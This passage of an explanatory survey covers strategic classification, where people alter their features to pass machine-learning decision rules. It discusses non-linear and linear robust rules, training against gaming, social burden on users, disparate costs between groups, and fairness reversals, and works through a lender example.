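Most methods covered so far use linear rules. In *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) study what changes when the boundary between acceptance and rejection is curved. In their model, users move to the nearest accepted point if it is within a distance α, so the rule in effect accepts everyone who starts within α of its accepted region.

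A straight boundary moves outward by α and stays straight, so the platform can cancel the shift, as the lender did with its threshold. A curved boundary also changes shape. If a rule accepts only people inside a circle of radius r, everyone within a circle of radius r + α can get in. If it rejects only people inside the circle, the rejected circle shrinks to radius r − α, and disappears if r is α or less.

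More generally, let κ be the curvature of the boundary, which is 1/r for a circle. It counts as positive where the boundary bends around accepted users and negative where it bends around rejected ones. After users move, the curvature is

κ/(1 + ακ).

This curvature stays below 1/α however large κ is, so the resulting boundary never bends around accepted users more tightly than a circle of radius α, and any sharp corner of the accepted region becomes a rounded arc. Where the boundary bends around rejected users, it becomes more sharply curved and can develop kinks. Any part that already bent around them more tightly than a circle of radius α has no effect on the resulting boundary. A narrow strip of rejected positions between two accepted regions vanishes, which can join the accepted regions or cut a rejected region in two.

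So there are some outcomes that no published rule can produce. Suppose a benefits office wants to help only people who score between 0.45 and 0.55, and anyone can move their score up or down by as much as 0.2. Even if the office accepts only a score of exactly 0.5, everyone who started between 0.3 and 0.7 can qualify. With more than one feature, the platform also can't limit acceptance to a very small region or a very narrow strip.

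### Why neural networks lose their flexibility

A large enough neural network can approximate any boundary as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation. When users respond strategically, the rule that the platform publishes can still approximate any boundary, but the decisions that users end up with cannot approximate every boundary. The same is true of every other model family with this property.

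Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld constructed cases where the loss is severe. In one, users sit one unit apart along a line and are alternately qualified and unqualified. Without gaming, a wavy enough rule classifies all of them correctly. With gaming, no rule can be right about more than a share

1/2 + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋

of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. If users can move 10 units, that is less than 55%. In another case every qualified user has unqualified ones close by on all sides, and the platform can do no better than to give everyone the same decision.

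Complexity after responses, D, can fall or rise here too. The set of all rules that reject only people inside some selection of tiny circles has infinite ordinary VC dimension, but users can step out of the circles, so every rule accepts everyone and D is 0. D can rise when rules accept people inside small circles that don't overlap. Nearby users can move into the circles, which effectively enlarges them, and if they grow enough to overlap, new combinations of acceptances become possible.

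For most neural networks, D is at least the ordinary VC dimension, because these networks can reproduce any of their decision patterns at a larger scale, where users are too far from the boundary to move. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld looked for a family of models with finite VC dimension and infinite D, but found none. They conjecture that none exists when moving a given distance costs every user the same.

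They also ran two experiments. In the first, they generated random polynomial rules of degree 1 to 10 for two features that ranged from −100 to 100. For each rule, they found the lowest-degree polynomial that closely matched its boundary after users had moved a distance of up to α, which they varied from 2 to 40. With small values of α, the degree hardly changed. As α grew, kinks appeared in the boundary and the degree rose. At the largest values, the degree was still higher than the original for simple rules, but it was much lower for complicated ones because users' moves had removed most of the original boundary.

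The second experiment used 25 qualified and 25 unqualified users drawn from two normal distributions. It tested the highest accuracy any rule could achieve on those 50 users when α was 0.5, 1 or 2. Without gaming, the highest accuracy is always 100%, since a flexible enough rule can draw a boundary around each person. With gaming, it fell below 100% when the groups overlapped, and fell further as α increased, but it was still well above the accuracy of the best straight line.

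But this measures how well a rule can fit people the platform has already seen. When two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best rule for new users is a straight line, and gaming does no lasting harm to a straight-line rule. Most of what the flexible rule lost in this experiment was the ability to memorise its sample. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld themselves suggest that gaming might reduce overfitting. A platform loses accuracy on new users only if the true pattern has details finer than the distance users can move, and neither experiment tested on real data how common that is.

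### When linear rules give the best guarantee

*Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* (Tang, Ho and Liu, 2021) gives a different reason to prefer linear rules. In its setting, the platform knows only some of the actions users can take and judges each rule by its worst possible outcome.

They give the example of a teacher who grades students on an exam and homework but cares only about the exam. Suppose that students who study pass each part with probability 0.8, independently, while students who copy answers pass only the homework, also with probability 0.8. All options take the same effort. The teacher could give one point for passing at least one part, or one point for each part passed. Both rules lead students to study.

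Suppose students discover an option that the teacher doesn't know about, such as working together, which gives them a 0.7 probability of passing the exam and a 0.9 probability of passing the homework. Under the first rule, studying earns an average of 0.96 points and the new option earns 0.97, so students switch and fewer of them pass the exam. Under the second rule, which is linear, both options earn an average of 1.6 points, so students have no reason to switch.

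The linear rule also protects the teacher against options nobody has thought of. Students will abandon studying only for something that earns at least 1.6 points on average. At most 1 of those points can come from homework, so at least 60% of students will still pass the exam. The first rule gives no such guarantee, because students would accept any trick that made them certain to pass the homework.

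Tang and colleagues proved that for any rule there is a linear one with a worst case at least as good. The proof assumes that

- the decision is a number, such as a grade or payment, and is worth exactly that number to the user;
- the features and the decision have upper and lower limits;
- the platform's payoff depends on the features users end up with, not on a hidden label;
- users who are indifferent between two options choose the one the platform prefers.

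These assumptions exclude the lender, because a loan decision jumps from no to yes at the threshold and so isn't linear in this sense, even if the score behind it is. The theorem fits payments that rise steadily with behaviour, like those in Kenya, somewhat better, although the platform there did care about a hidden trait. Finding the best linear rule is still NP-hard in general. And a platform that already knows nearly everything users can do may prefer a non-linear rule that does better in the cases it expects.

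### Training a neural network against gaming

SERM, Levanon and Rosenfeld's training method, requires a score that is linear in what users can change. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, June 2026) removes this requirement by restating the user's problem.

As with SERM, the jump in users' benefit at the decision boundary, here from −1 to 1, interferes with training. An earlier workaround replaced the decision with the model's score h, so simulated users aimed for a high score instead of acceptance. Some moved much further than acceptance required, and others didn't move when they could have done so and been accepted.

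Geary and colleagues instead look for the cheapest position z that satisfies two constraints:

h(z) ≥ γ and c(x, z) ≤ 2.

The first constraint says that the model accepts z, with γ as a tiny safety margin. The second says that the move costs no more than acceptance is worth. A standard technique, the method of Lagrange multipliers, puts a price on breaking each constraint and combines everything into one quantity:

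c(x, z) + μ₁(γ − h(z)) + μ₂(c(x, z) − 2).

The algorithm repeatedly adjusts z to lower this quantity and raises the penalty weight, μ₁ or μ₂, on any constraint that z still violates. At the end, it leaves the user at x unless z is both accepted and within the user's budget.

Like SERM, the method accounts for how z would shift if the model's weights changed. The platform can calculate this shift by applying the implicit function theorem to the equations that hold at the solution, so it doesn't have to repeat the search for every weight.

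Nobody can calculate the exact best response to a neural network. But because of the final check, every successful move the algorithm finds is one a real user could make, so an algorithm that finds more of them is closer to the best response. Against ordinary neural networks, the new algorithm found more than the old one on eight of nine datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of credit records, it found that 20.9% of users could game the model, while the old one found 5.0%.

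The table shows percentage accuracy after simulated gaming for networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. The last column gives results for the full new method, which accounts for how users' moves depend on the network's weights.

| Dataset | Ignores gaming | Retrained, old simulation | Retrained, new simulation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
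| Credit card default | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Employee | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR analytics | 78.8 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile | 62.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water quality | 60.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The new method did best on six datasets and tied with training that ignores gaming on a seventh. On average it beat training that ignores gaming by about two percentage points, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. It came last on HR analytics, and on Mobile it was more than 21 points behind simple retraining with the same simulated users. On six datasets, retraining with the old simulation did worse than ignoring gaming, so training with a poor model of users can give worse results than training without one.

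The simulated users may still be too easy to defend against. Geary and colleagues say they set the difficulty of changing features so that about half of users could game a linear model, but their algorithm never found more than 38% who could game one. A network could therefore score well partly because the algorithm fails to find ways to game it. The tests also treated every feature as equally easy to change.

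Geary and colleagues acknowledge that a robust model can wrongly reject people who would not otherwise have gamed it. In one of their illustrations, the trained network was inaccurate when nobody changed their features and did well only after qualified users changed theirs. Those users have to manipulate their features to get the correct decision, and the paper offers no remedy.

### Random rules for users who arrive one at a time

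The results so far assume that the platform trains once on a fixed set of records. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, by Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), considers a platform that meets users one by one and can change its rule each time. The platform knows which moves are possible, but it sees each user's features and true label only after the user has moved. The question is whether it makes fewer mistakes if it picks its rules at random.

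The platform draws a rule at random and reveals it before the user responds. Revealing only the probability of each rule would be worse, because users could respond to those probabilities, and the platform might keep making mistakes at a constant rate forever.

Suppose the platform has n candidate rules, one of which is never wrong. It can simply use each rule until it makes a mistake and then try the next, which leads to at most n − 1 mistakes. The randomised method keeps a list of rules that could still be perfect. For each user, it does one of two things:

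1. With a small probability p, it accepts everyone. The user has no reason to move, so the platform sees their true features and can cross off every rule that would have been wrong about them.
2. Otherwise, it applies a rule drawn at random from the list.

If few of the rules on the list are wrong about a user, a random one will probably be right. If many are wrong, accepting everyone removes many at once. For T users, the expected number of mistakes is at most

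pT + ((1 − p)/p) · log n,

and the best p is about √(log n/T). With 1,000 rules and 10,000 users, this comes to about 520 mistakes, compared with up to 999 from trying the rules in turn. With a million users, the limit for the randomised method is over 5,000, so trying the rules in turn has the better guarantee.

Hutton and colleagues proved that this weakness isn't specific to their algorithm. In their hardest case, each rule accepts people at only one of n doors, and an unqualified user can reach every door but one. Only the rule for that door keeps the user out, and each mistake eliminates just one other rule. The full construction also includes qualified users, so a platform can't avoid mistakes by rejecting everyone. In cases like this, randomising can reduce mistakes early on but not in the long run.

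Randomising helps more when no rule is perfect. The platform then compares its mistakes with those of the best single rule in hindsight. For T users and n rules, earlier work had limited the excess to an amount proportional to T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. Hutton and colleagues reduced this limit to √(T log n), which is the best possible even when no one games the rules. With a million users and 1,000 rules, the two limits are about 67,000 and 2,600 extra mistakes, leaving out constant factors. The improvement comes from learning from rejections too. People change their features only if doing so gets them accepted, so anyone the platform rejects must be showing their true features.

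To reach that limit, the platform sometimes has to accept everyone, even if no rule in its original family does so. If it uses only rules from the family, the number of additional mistakes may grow in proportion to n. Occasionally accepting everyone adds little to the total in the proof, which counts all mistakes equally. But in the example with 10,000 users, a lender would accept everyone about 260 times, and a few bad loans could cost it more than many missed good ones.

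## How robust rules shift costs onto users

The lender in the worked example recovers all the accuracy it had lost to gaming by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Under the higher threshold, however, some applicants spend money or effort to get a loan they used to get without either, and others who would have repaid no longer get one.

### Social burden

Milli and colleagues measure this cost with a quantity they call social burden. For a rule h, it is

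B(h) = average, over users with y = 1, of the lowest c(x, x') for which h(x') = 1.

This measure averages the minimum cost each truly qualified person must incur to be accepted. That cost is zero for anyone the rule accepts as they are.

In the lender's case, an applicant who starts at x, below a threshold of t, needs 5(t − x) to reach it. Because the chance of repaying equals the score, the density of qualified applicants at x is 2x. The burden is therefore

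B(t) = ∫₀ᵗ 5(t − x) · 2x dx = 10t³/6.

| Published threshold | Accuracy | Social burden | Qualified applicants who get in | Average amount qualified applicants spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 91% | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 84% | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 75% | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.43 | 44% | 0.16 |

The last row is the threshold of the strict lender, which loses three times as much on a bad loan as it gains on a good one.

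Burden is much higher than spending because it includes the cost of reaching the threshold even for people who choose not to pay it. At a threshold of 0.95, qualified applicants would have to spend an average of 1.43 to get a loan worth 1. Nobody spends that much, and more than half of qualified applicants give up.

Milli and colleagues count these people on purpose, because they doubt that real users find their best response and wanted a measure that holds however people behave. An alternative, the average net benefit to qualified users, does assume best responses. In the example it falls from 0.84 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.64 at 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.95, so the two measures agree here, though they will disagree later in this section. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the share of good users who adapt. By that measure, a threshold so high that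 everyone gave up would appear to place no burden on users.

### Why a more accurate threshold costs users more

Milli and colleagues proved that any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 also imposes a higher social burden. The proof assumes that the cost of a move depends only on the user's chance of being qualified, as judged from their features before and after the move. As in their result on thresholds described earlier, looking better costs more the further users go, and looking worse is free. The proof also assumes that every user has some chance of being qualified.

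The argument then runs as follows.

1. Users who move take the cheapest way in, which is the accepted position with the lowest chance of a good label. Every rule therefore works like a threshold on that chance.
2. Raising the threshold never makes anyone's cheapest way in cheaper, so the burden cannot fall.
3. As that earlier result established, no threshold below 0.5 beats 0.5 after gaming, so a platform that does better must have gone higher.
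4. If accuracy differs between two thresholds, some people get in under the lower one but not the higher one. Some of them are qualified, and the higher threshold costs them more, so the burden is strictly greater.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improves the lender's accuracy but increases the burden on users, and the trade-off worsens as the threshold rises. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds three percentage points of accuracy and 0.15 to the burden, while going from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only one more point of accuracy and another 0.21 to the burden. Some gains in accuracy also help users. A lender that had set its threshold too high, at 0.9, could lower it to 0.7 and improve both figures.

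Most work on strategic classification recommends the top of this range, but Milli and colleagues think a platform should usually stop somewhere inside it. Their example is an aid organisation that uses a model to decide where to send help after a disaster. The people who qualify are those in greatest need, and they may find it hardest to change their records, so a strict threshold would be cruel. But supplies are limited, and ignoring false claims would waste them.

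They also see an advantage in platforms that don't fully anticipate gaming. The lender that kept refitting on its latest data stopped at a threshold of 0.6, a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own behaviour. Under slightly stronger assumptions, all such equilibria lie between 0.5 and the Stackelberg threshold. Compared with a lender at the Stackelberg threshold, the refitting lender is one point less accurate, but its applicants' burden is more than a third lower.

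### When one group pays more than another

So far every applicant has faced the same cost. Suppose the applicants form two equally large groups with the same scores and the same chances of repaying, but raising a score costs 5 per unit in group A and 10 in group B. Members of A can raise their scores by up to 0.2, and members of B by only 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 is right for A, but it shuts out members of B who start between 0.5 and 0.6, 55% of whom would repay.

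The lender could publish a threshold of 0.6, which is right for B but lets in members of A who start at 0.4 or above. The most accurate single threshold for everyone is 0.65. At that threshold, the lender wrongly accepts members of A who start between 0.45 and 0.5 and wrongly refuses members of B who start between 0.5 and 0.55.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that errors generally favor the group with lower costs. In its model, features determine who is qualified, and the platform knows both groups' costs of changing their features but must apply the same rule to both. Group B faces higher costs than group A. For example, the same test-preparation course is a greater burden on a family with less money, which the model treats as a higher cost. The score at which B's members are truly qualified is no higher than A's. Under these conditions,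 any rule worth considering errs only by accepting unqualified members of A and rejecting qualified members of B. The result also holds with several features if costs are linear.

Which group the platform serves better can depend on something nobody chose, namely whether each further point of score costs users more or less than the last. Hu and colleagues work out the case where scores are evenly spread, the groups are the same size, false positives and false negatives matter equally, and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. The platform then picks the threshold that is right for group B if each further point costs less than the last, and the one that is right for group A if each costs more.

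Higher costs also widen the difference in burden. If group B pays κ times as much as group A for every move and the groups are otherwise alike, Milli and colleagues show that

burden of B − burden of A = (κ − 1) × burden of A.

With κ = 2, this gap between the groups grows from 0.21 to 0.57 when the lender raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to protect itself against gaming.

Even when two groups face equal costs, qualified people in one group may bear a larger burden because they start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer that counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful non-native speakers, who therefore look less qualified than they are.

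### The credit-score experiment

Milli and colleagues looked for this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They counted people as qualified if they did not fall 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders typically require a score of about 58 on this scale for their best interest rates. Among qualified people, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. At every score, the share of qualified borrowers who fell below it was at least as large for Black borrowers as for white borrowers.

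The researchers then assumed that each extra point costs α, the same for everyone, and calculated the burden for each group at thresholds from 0 to 100. The gap between the groups grew as the threshold rose, whatever the value of α. When they assumed that points cost Black borrowers more, the gap grew even faster.

Most of this follows from the assumption about costs. With a constant price per point, the gap at a threshold τ is

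α × the sum, over all scores up to τ, of (share of Black repayers below that score − share of white repayers below it).

No term in the sum is negative, so a higher threshold can only add to it. The data show a difference in scores that is large enough to matter. They don't measure what a point costs anyone, so the experiment establishes the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars or hours.

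### Why a subsidy can backfire

The platform could pay part of group B's costs, but Hu and colleagues found that this subsidy can leave every applicant worse off or no better off, including those who receive it.

In the main example, members of group A are truly qualified if they score at least 0.4, and members of group B if they score at least 0.3. The groups are the same size, and scores are evenly spread. Moving from a score of x to a score of y costs 8(√y − √x) + (y − x) in group A and 12(√y − √x) in group B.

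| | No subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Share of their costs that members of B pay | 100% | 55.8% |
| Unqualified people accepted | A, from 0.272 to 0.4 | none |
| Qualified people rejected | none | B, from 0.3 to 0.348 |

Without a subsidy, the platform can classify B correctly and misjudge 6.4% of all applicants, or classify A correctly and misjudge 6.5%, so it chooses the first option. The second option uses a stricter threshold, which the subsidy helps more members of B reach, cutting that option's error rate to 2.4%. The platform therefore switches to the stricter threshold, which costs members of B more than the subsidy gives them. Someone in B who starts at 0.35 pays 0.47 to get in without the subsidy and 0.99 with it, even after the platform covers nearly half the cost.

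The theorem proves only that such cases exist. Hu and colleagues offer further examples, including some with linear costs, to show that they aren't oddities. In the lending example, if the lender paid half of group B's costs, it would raise its threshold from 0.65 to 0.7. Members of B who start between 0.5 and 0.6 would gain, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 would lose. These gains and losses would cancel out exactly across group B, while group A would have only losses.

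Changing the threshold causes the harm, so Hu and colleagues suggest that a platform that wants to help should offer the subsidy and keep its old threshold. A platform that pays for subsidies only to improve its own accuracy has no reason to keep the old threshold.

### Putting users' costs into the training objective

The trade-off that Milli and colleagues proved comes from training for accuracy alone, and a designer can train for something else. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld add a term to the loss that represents users' interests, with a weight λ that sets how much it counts. They tried three versions:

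- a penalty equal to the total social burden of qualified users in the training data;
- a reward for users' net benefit, which is the value of the decision minus what they spend to get it;
- a penalty for each user whom the model rejects and who has no worthwhile way to reverse the decision.

The case of the lender whose bad borrowers all start at 0.49 and good ones at 0.51 shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. The threshold of 0.7 makes no mistakes there, but every good borrower has to spend 0.95 to get a loan worth 1.

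The test used credit-card customers' records, labeled by whether each customer defaulted. Levanon and Rosenfeld trained models with different values of λ on a sample of 3,000 and simulated the users' responses. In all three versions, a mild penalty or reward led to a large improvement for users "at little or no cost to accuracy".

This is compatible with the proof, for two reasons. First, accuracy hardly changes near its maximum, so a slightly less accurate rule can be much easier on users. If the lender published 0.65 instead of 0.7, it would lose a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy and cut the burden by a fifth. Second, with many features, equally accurate rules can differ in the burden they place on users. The proof excludes this second possibility by assuming that cost depends only on the chance of being qualified.

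Accuracy can rise while the burden on qualified users falls. In the synthetic example from *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, announcing three possible rules was more accurate than publishing one, and it also lowered the burden because the single straight boundary had made all its mistakes on qualified people. For any fixed rule, though, announcing alternatives alongside it can only raise the burden, so the reduction also depends on retraining the rule.

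The designer also has to choose the right penalty. Using the lender's second set of records, which cost twice as much to change, would halve applicants' spending without changing who is accepted. Yet the social burden would rise from 0.57 to 0.72, because it includes the hypothetical cost of reaching the threshold for qualified people far below it, and that cost has risen. Penalizing social burden would therefore discourage the lender from using these records. Rewarding users' net benefit would encourage their use, and is the better choice here if people respond roughly as the model predicts.

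Lowering the average burden may still leave one group with a much heavier burden than another. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, limit the gap directly. On American credit scores, the most accurate pair of thresholds for Black and white applicants was right 88% of the time. Requiring that Black applicants face no higher average burden than white applicants lowered accuracy to 86%.

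They also predicted which Californians earned more than $50,000, assuming that the same change in features costs Black people twice as much as it costs white people. The limit reduced the gap in average costs between the groups from 2.23 to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 84% to 82%. Requiring equal acceptance rates, a more common fairness constraint, still left a gap of 1.12.

The credit-score result depends on giving each group its own threshold. With a single threshold, set at any level, the gap never favoured Black applicants. Hu and colleagues ruled out separate thresholds in their model because few decision-makers can openly apply different rules to different groups, particularly when a legally protected characteristic defines those groups. A lender could also close the gap without making anyone better off, by raising the threshold for white applicants.

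## Keeping decisions fair when users manipulate

Designers concerned about fairness more often constrain a model's decisions than the effort people need to get them. They usually check the constraint on data collected before anyone responded to the model. Once users respond, the constraint may no longer hold, and the group it was meant to help can end up worse off than with no constraint.

### Two meanings of fairness

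Group fairness requires some rate to be equal, or nearly so, across groups. It may be the acceptance rate among all members of a group (demographic parity), among the qualified members (the true positive rate) or among the unqualified ones (the false positive rate). Equalised odds requires the last two to match at once. A designer can add the gap between groups A and B to the training objective as a penalty:

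maximise (1 − α) · accuracy − α · |rate for A − rate for B|,

where α sets how much fairness counts.

Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar treatment. In its usual mathematical form, two people's chances of acceptance may differ by at most a constant M times the distance between their features. Someone has to choose M and decide how to measure distance.

A rule can satisfy group fairness without satisfying individual fairness. Suppose half of each group has one set of features, the other half has nearly the same features, and the rule accepts only the first half. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, but nearly identical people get opposite decisions. Conversely, an individually fair rule can accept one group far more often if that group's members have higher scores.

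### How a fair rule becomes less fair

*Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) compares rules trained for accuracy alone with rules trained under a group-fairness constraint. Neither kind is trained to account for gaming. Users cannot lie about their group, and group membership cannot be used to make decisions. The paper finds that once users respond, the fairness-constrained rule can produce a larger gap between groups than the accuracy-only rule, which it calls a fairness reversal.

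The lender from the worked example shows how this happens. Suppose its applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B. Group B makes up three-quarters of the applicants who score below 0.4 and a third of those who score above it. As before, an applicant's chance of repaying equals their score, regardless of group.

Without gaming, the most accurate threshold is 0.5, which accepts 67% of group A and 33% of group B. A lender that wants to cut the gap between these rates to 27 percentage points can raise the threshold to 0.6, because most of the additional people it rejects belong to A. (A threshold below 0.27 would also meet the target, but it would reduce accuracy much more.) Applicants can then respond by raising their scores by up to 0.2.

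| Rule | Applicants respond? | A accepted | B accepted | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate, threshold 0.5 | no | 67% | 33% | 33 points | 0.75 |
| fair, threshold 0.6 | no | 53% | 27% | 27 points | 0.74 |
| accurate, threshold 0.5 | yes | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 0.71 |
| fair, threshold 0.6 | yes | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 0.74 |

The fair rule now has a larger gap than the accurate rule, and its acceptance rate for group B is 15 percentage points lower. It had narrowed the gap by excluding people just above 0.5, who were mostly from group A, but those people are close enough to the new threshold to get back in by gaming. Under the accurate rule, more than half of those who get in by gaming are from group B.

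The general argument follows the same lines for a single score:

1. As the threshold rises from its lowest value, the gap between groups grows to a single peak and then shrinks. In the example the peak is at 0.4.
2. If the fair threshold is higher than the accurate one and has a smaller gap without gaming, it must lie beyond the peak, where the gap is shrinking.
3. Gaming has the same effect as lowering both thresholds, and it keeps them in the same order.
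4. If users can move far enough to bring the fair threshold down to the peak, the accurate threshold is already on the other side, where its gap is smaller.

Estornell and colleagues proved that a reversal occurs for some range of manipulation budgets if and only if the fair threshold is the higher of the two, so no reversal occurs when the fair rule works by accepting more people. In the example, the range runs from a budget of about 0.14 to 0.6, at which point both rules accept everybody.

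Whether the fair threshold is higher than the accurate one depends on the score at which the advantaged group starts to be over-represented. If that score is below the accurate threshold, as it is here (0.4 against 0.5), the best fair rule is stricter than the accurate one for some range of α. The proof assumes that the chance of a good label and the advantaged group's share of users each cross their relevant average only once as the score rises.

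The stricter rule may also become the more accurate one, as in the table. When the lender raises its threshold to make its decisions fairer, it also makes half of the correction needed for gaming.

This suggests a partial remedy, at least when everyone faces the same known cost. A lender that publishes a cutoff of 0.8 instead of 0.6 accepts everyone who started above 0.6, and the gap returns to 27 points. But the social burden rises from 0.36 to 0.85.

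### Where reversals appeared

Estornell and colleagues looked for reversals in three standard datasets, with race as the group. They first trained thresholds on single features, then trained logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks on all the ordered features. They used two existing algorithms to produce the fair versions.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Single features | All features together |
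|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | passing the bar exam | fair threshold usually higher, so reversals occur | reversals common |
| Community Crime | whether a community has high crime | fair threshold usually higher, so reversals occur | reversals common |
| Recidivism | reoffending | fair threshold usually higher, so reversals occur | reversals rare or absent |

On the first two datasets, reversals were common across fairness measures, model types and fair training algorithms. The results differed on the recidivism data once the models could use every feature. Estornell and colleagues partly attribute this to weaker links between group membership and the features that predict reoffending, which make it easier for a fair model to separate the two. One feature was an exception even when used alone: a count of miscellaneous juvenile offences produced hardly any gap at any threshold.

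An algorithm simulated the manipulation in these datasets, searching for each user's best move within a budget and treating all features as equally easy to change. That assumption is strange for a defendant's juvenile record, and the "users" in the crime data are whole communities. The experiments show that real differences between groups are often of the kind that produces a reversal, but nobody has measured how often deployed fair models reverse.

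The remedies below have had little testing on real users either. Researchers have tested them by computing people's responses from a formula, except in one hiring study where language models rewrote real résumés.

### Drawing the threshold at random

Any fixed threshold sharply divides people who are nearly the same. At the lender's threshold of 0.7, an applicant who starts at 0.51 spends 0.95 and gets the loan, while one who starts at 0.49 would have to spend 1.05, so they spend nothing and are refused.

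Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, apply individual fairness both to decisions and to what people spend on manipulation. The difference between two people's decisions, or between their spending, may be at most a constant M times the distance between them. Zuo and Khalili proved that a fixed threshold violates both versions for every M, provided that any change in features changes the score by at least a proportionate amount. Two people on opposite sides of the threshold can be so close together that they are treated more differently than M allows.

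Their remedy is to draw the threshold at random. Let p(t) be the probability density of threshold t. The chance of acceptance then rises gradually with the starting score, and it rises fastest where p is largest, so a cap on p(t) guarantees individual fairness. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Divide the range of possible thresholds into K intervals and estimate the error rate in each from labelled data.
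2. Work out the cap L from M, the cost function and how quickly the score changes with the features.
3. Choose a density p₁, …, p_K for each interval to minimise the expected error rate, with no density above L and a total probability of 1.

The third step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Without further constraints, the solution fills the most accurate intervals first, each up to the cap, until all the probability is assigned.

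For the lender, suppose M is 5, so that a difference of 0.01 in score may change the chance of a loan by at most 5 percentage points. The cap is then also 5, and the best rule draws the threshold uniformly between 0.6 and 0.8. The applicant at 0.49 now has a 45% chance of a loan, and the one at 0.51 has a 55% chance. On average they spend 0.35 and 0.40. Expected accuracy falls only from 0.750 to 0.747. With a stricter M of 2, the thresholds range from 0.45 to 0.95 and expected accuracy falls to 0.73.

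The same program can also equalise acceptance rates between groups by giving each group its own distribution of thresholds and adding one linear constraint. This requires the platform to openly treat the groups differently. Zuo and Khalili report that on real datasets their method reduces unfairness and improves the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

I think the violation matters less than the theorem suggests, because the two differences offset each other. At a fixed threshold of 0.7, the applicant at 0.51 gains a net 0.05 and the one at 0.49 gains nothing, a small difference between similar people. The case for randomising is stronger if acceptance matters in ways the model's single unit of benefit leaves out, or if people don't respond optimally.

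Randomising also gives similar applicants similar chances, but they can still receive different decisions. If the lender draws a separate threshold for each applicant, two people who both start at 0.5 get opposite decisions half the time. The cost calculation also assumes that people learn their threshold before they respond, so the lender has to tell each applicant their threshold.

### Disclosing part of a fairness constraint

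Some platforms might prefer not to reveal how they pursue fairness. According to *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), keeping the fairness constraint private leads qualified people to misjudge what they need to do and miss out, but making it public lets advantaged users game it and cause a fairness reversal.

In their analysis, each group has its own threshold. Suppose the lender sets 0.75 for group A and 0.65 for group B, but applicants believe that everyone faces 0.7. Members of A who start between 0.55 and 0.7 raise their scores to 0.7 or give up, and the lender refuses them, although reaching 0.75 would have been worth it to them. Members of B who start between 0.5 and 0.65 get loans but spend 0.25 more than they had to. Lv and colleagues prove that keeping the thresholds secret lowers the number of qualified people accepted and raises what users spend.

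The proof includes a loss of qualified people in both groups, but the loss in B is doubtful, because a member of B who aims too high still gets a loan. The only members of B who lose loans are those who could reach 0.65 but not 0.7, so in this example secrecy mostly excludes members of the advantaged group.

The proposed compromise is to publish a list of constraints that the platform might be using and hide which one it uses. The list might contain no constraint, demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, which requires accepted people in each group to be equally likely to be qualified. Users start with a belief about each candidate and learn by applying repeatedly. In each round, a user:

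1. chooses the features with the highest expected benefit, given their current beliefs;
2. submits them and sees the decision;
3. multiplies the belief in each candidate by the probability of that decision under that candidate, raised to a power η, and rescales the beliefs to add up to 1.

Suppose a user assigns 25% probability to each of four candidates and is then rejected. If rejection was 20%, 80%, 50% and 50% likely under the four candidates, then with η = 1 the user's beliefs become 10%, 40%, 25% and 25%. With a smaller η, users learn more slowly.

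Lv and colleagues simulated up to 40 rounds on credit, income, diabetes and synthetic payment data. They report a smaller gap in acceptance rates than under full disclosure, while the acceptance of qualified people matched and often exceeded it. They also varied how fast users learn:

| Learning rate η | Gap in acceptance rates, round 5 | Gap, round 40 | Qualified acceptance measure, round 5 | Same measure, round 40 |
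|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.170 | 0.188 | 0.545 | 0.573 |
| 0.1 | 0.181 | 0.193 | 0.553 | 0.590 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.561 | 0.597 |

Both figures rise as users learn. This is expected, because Lv and colleagues also proved that users' beliefs converge on the true constraint if they can use the decisions to tell the candidate constraints apart. Partial disclosure therefore becomes full disclosure in the long run, so it protects against gaming only temporarily.

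The main comparison may also overstate the method's benefits. It used a learning rate of 0.002. By the formula above, 40 rounds at that rate would raise a belief from 25% to only about 29%, even if every decision were ten times as likely under the true constraint as under the others. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that beliefs converge quickly. The number of rounds is also unrealistic, since few people apply for the same loan 40 times.

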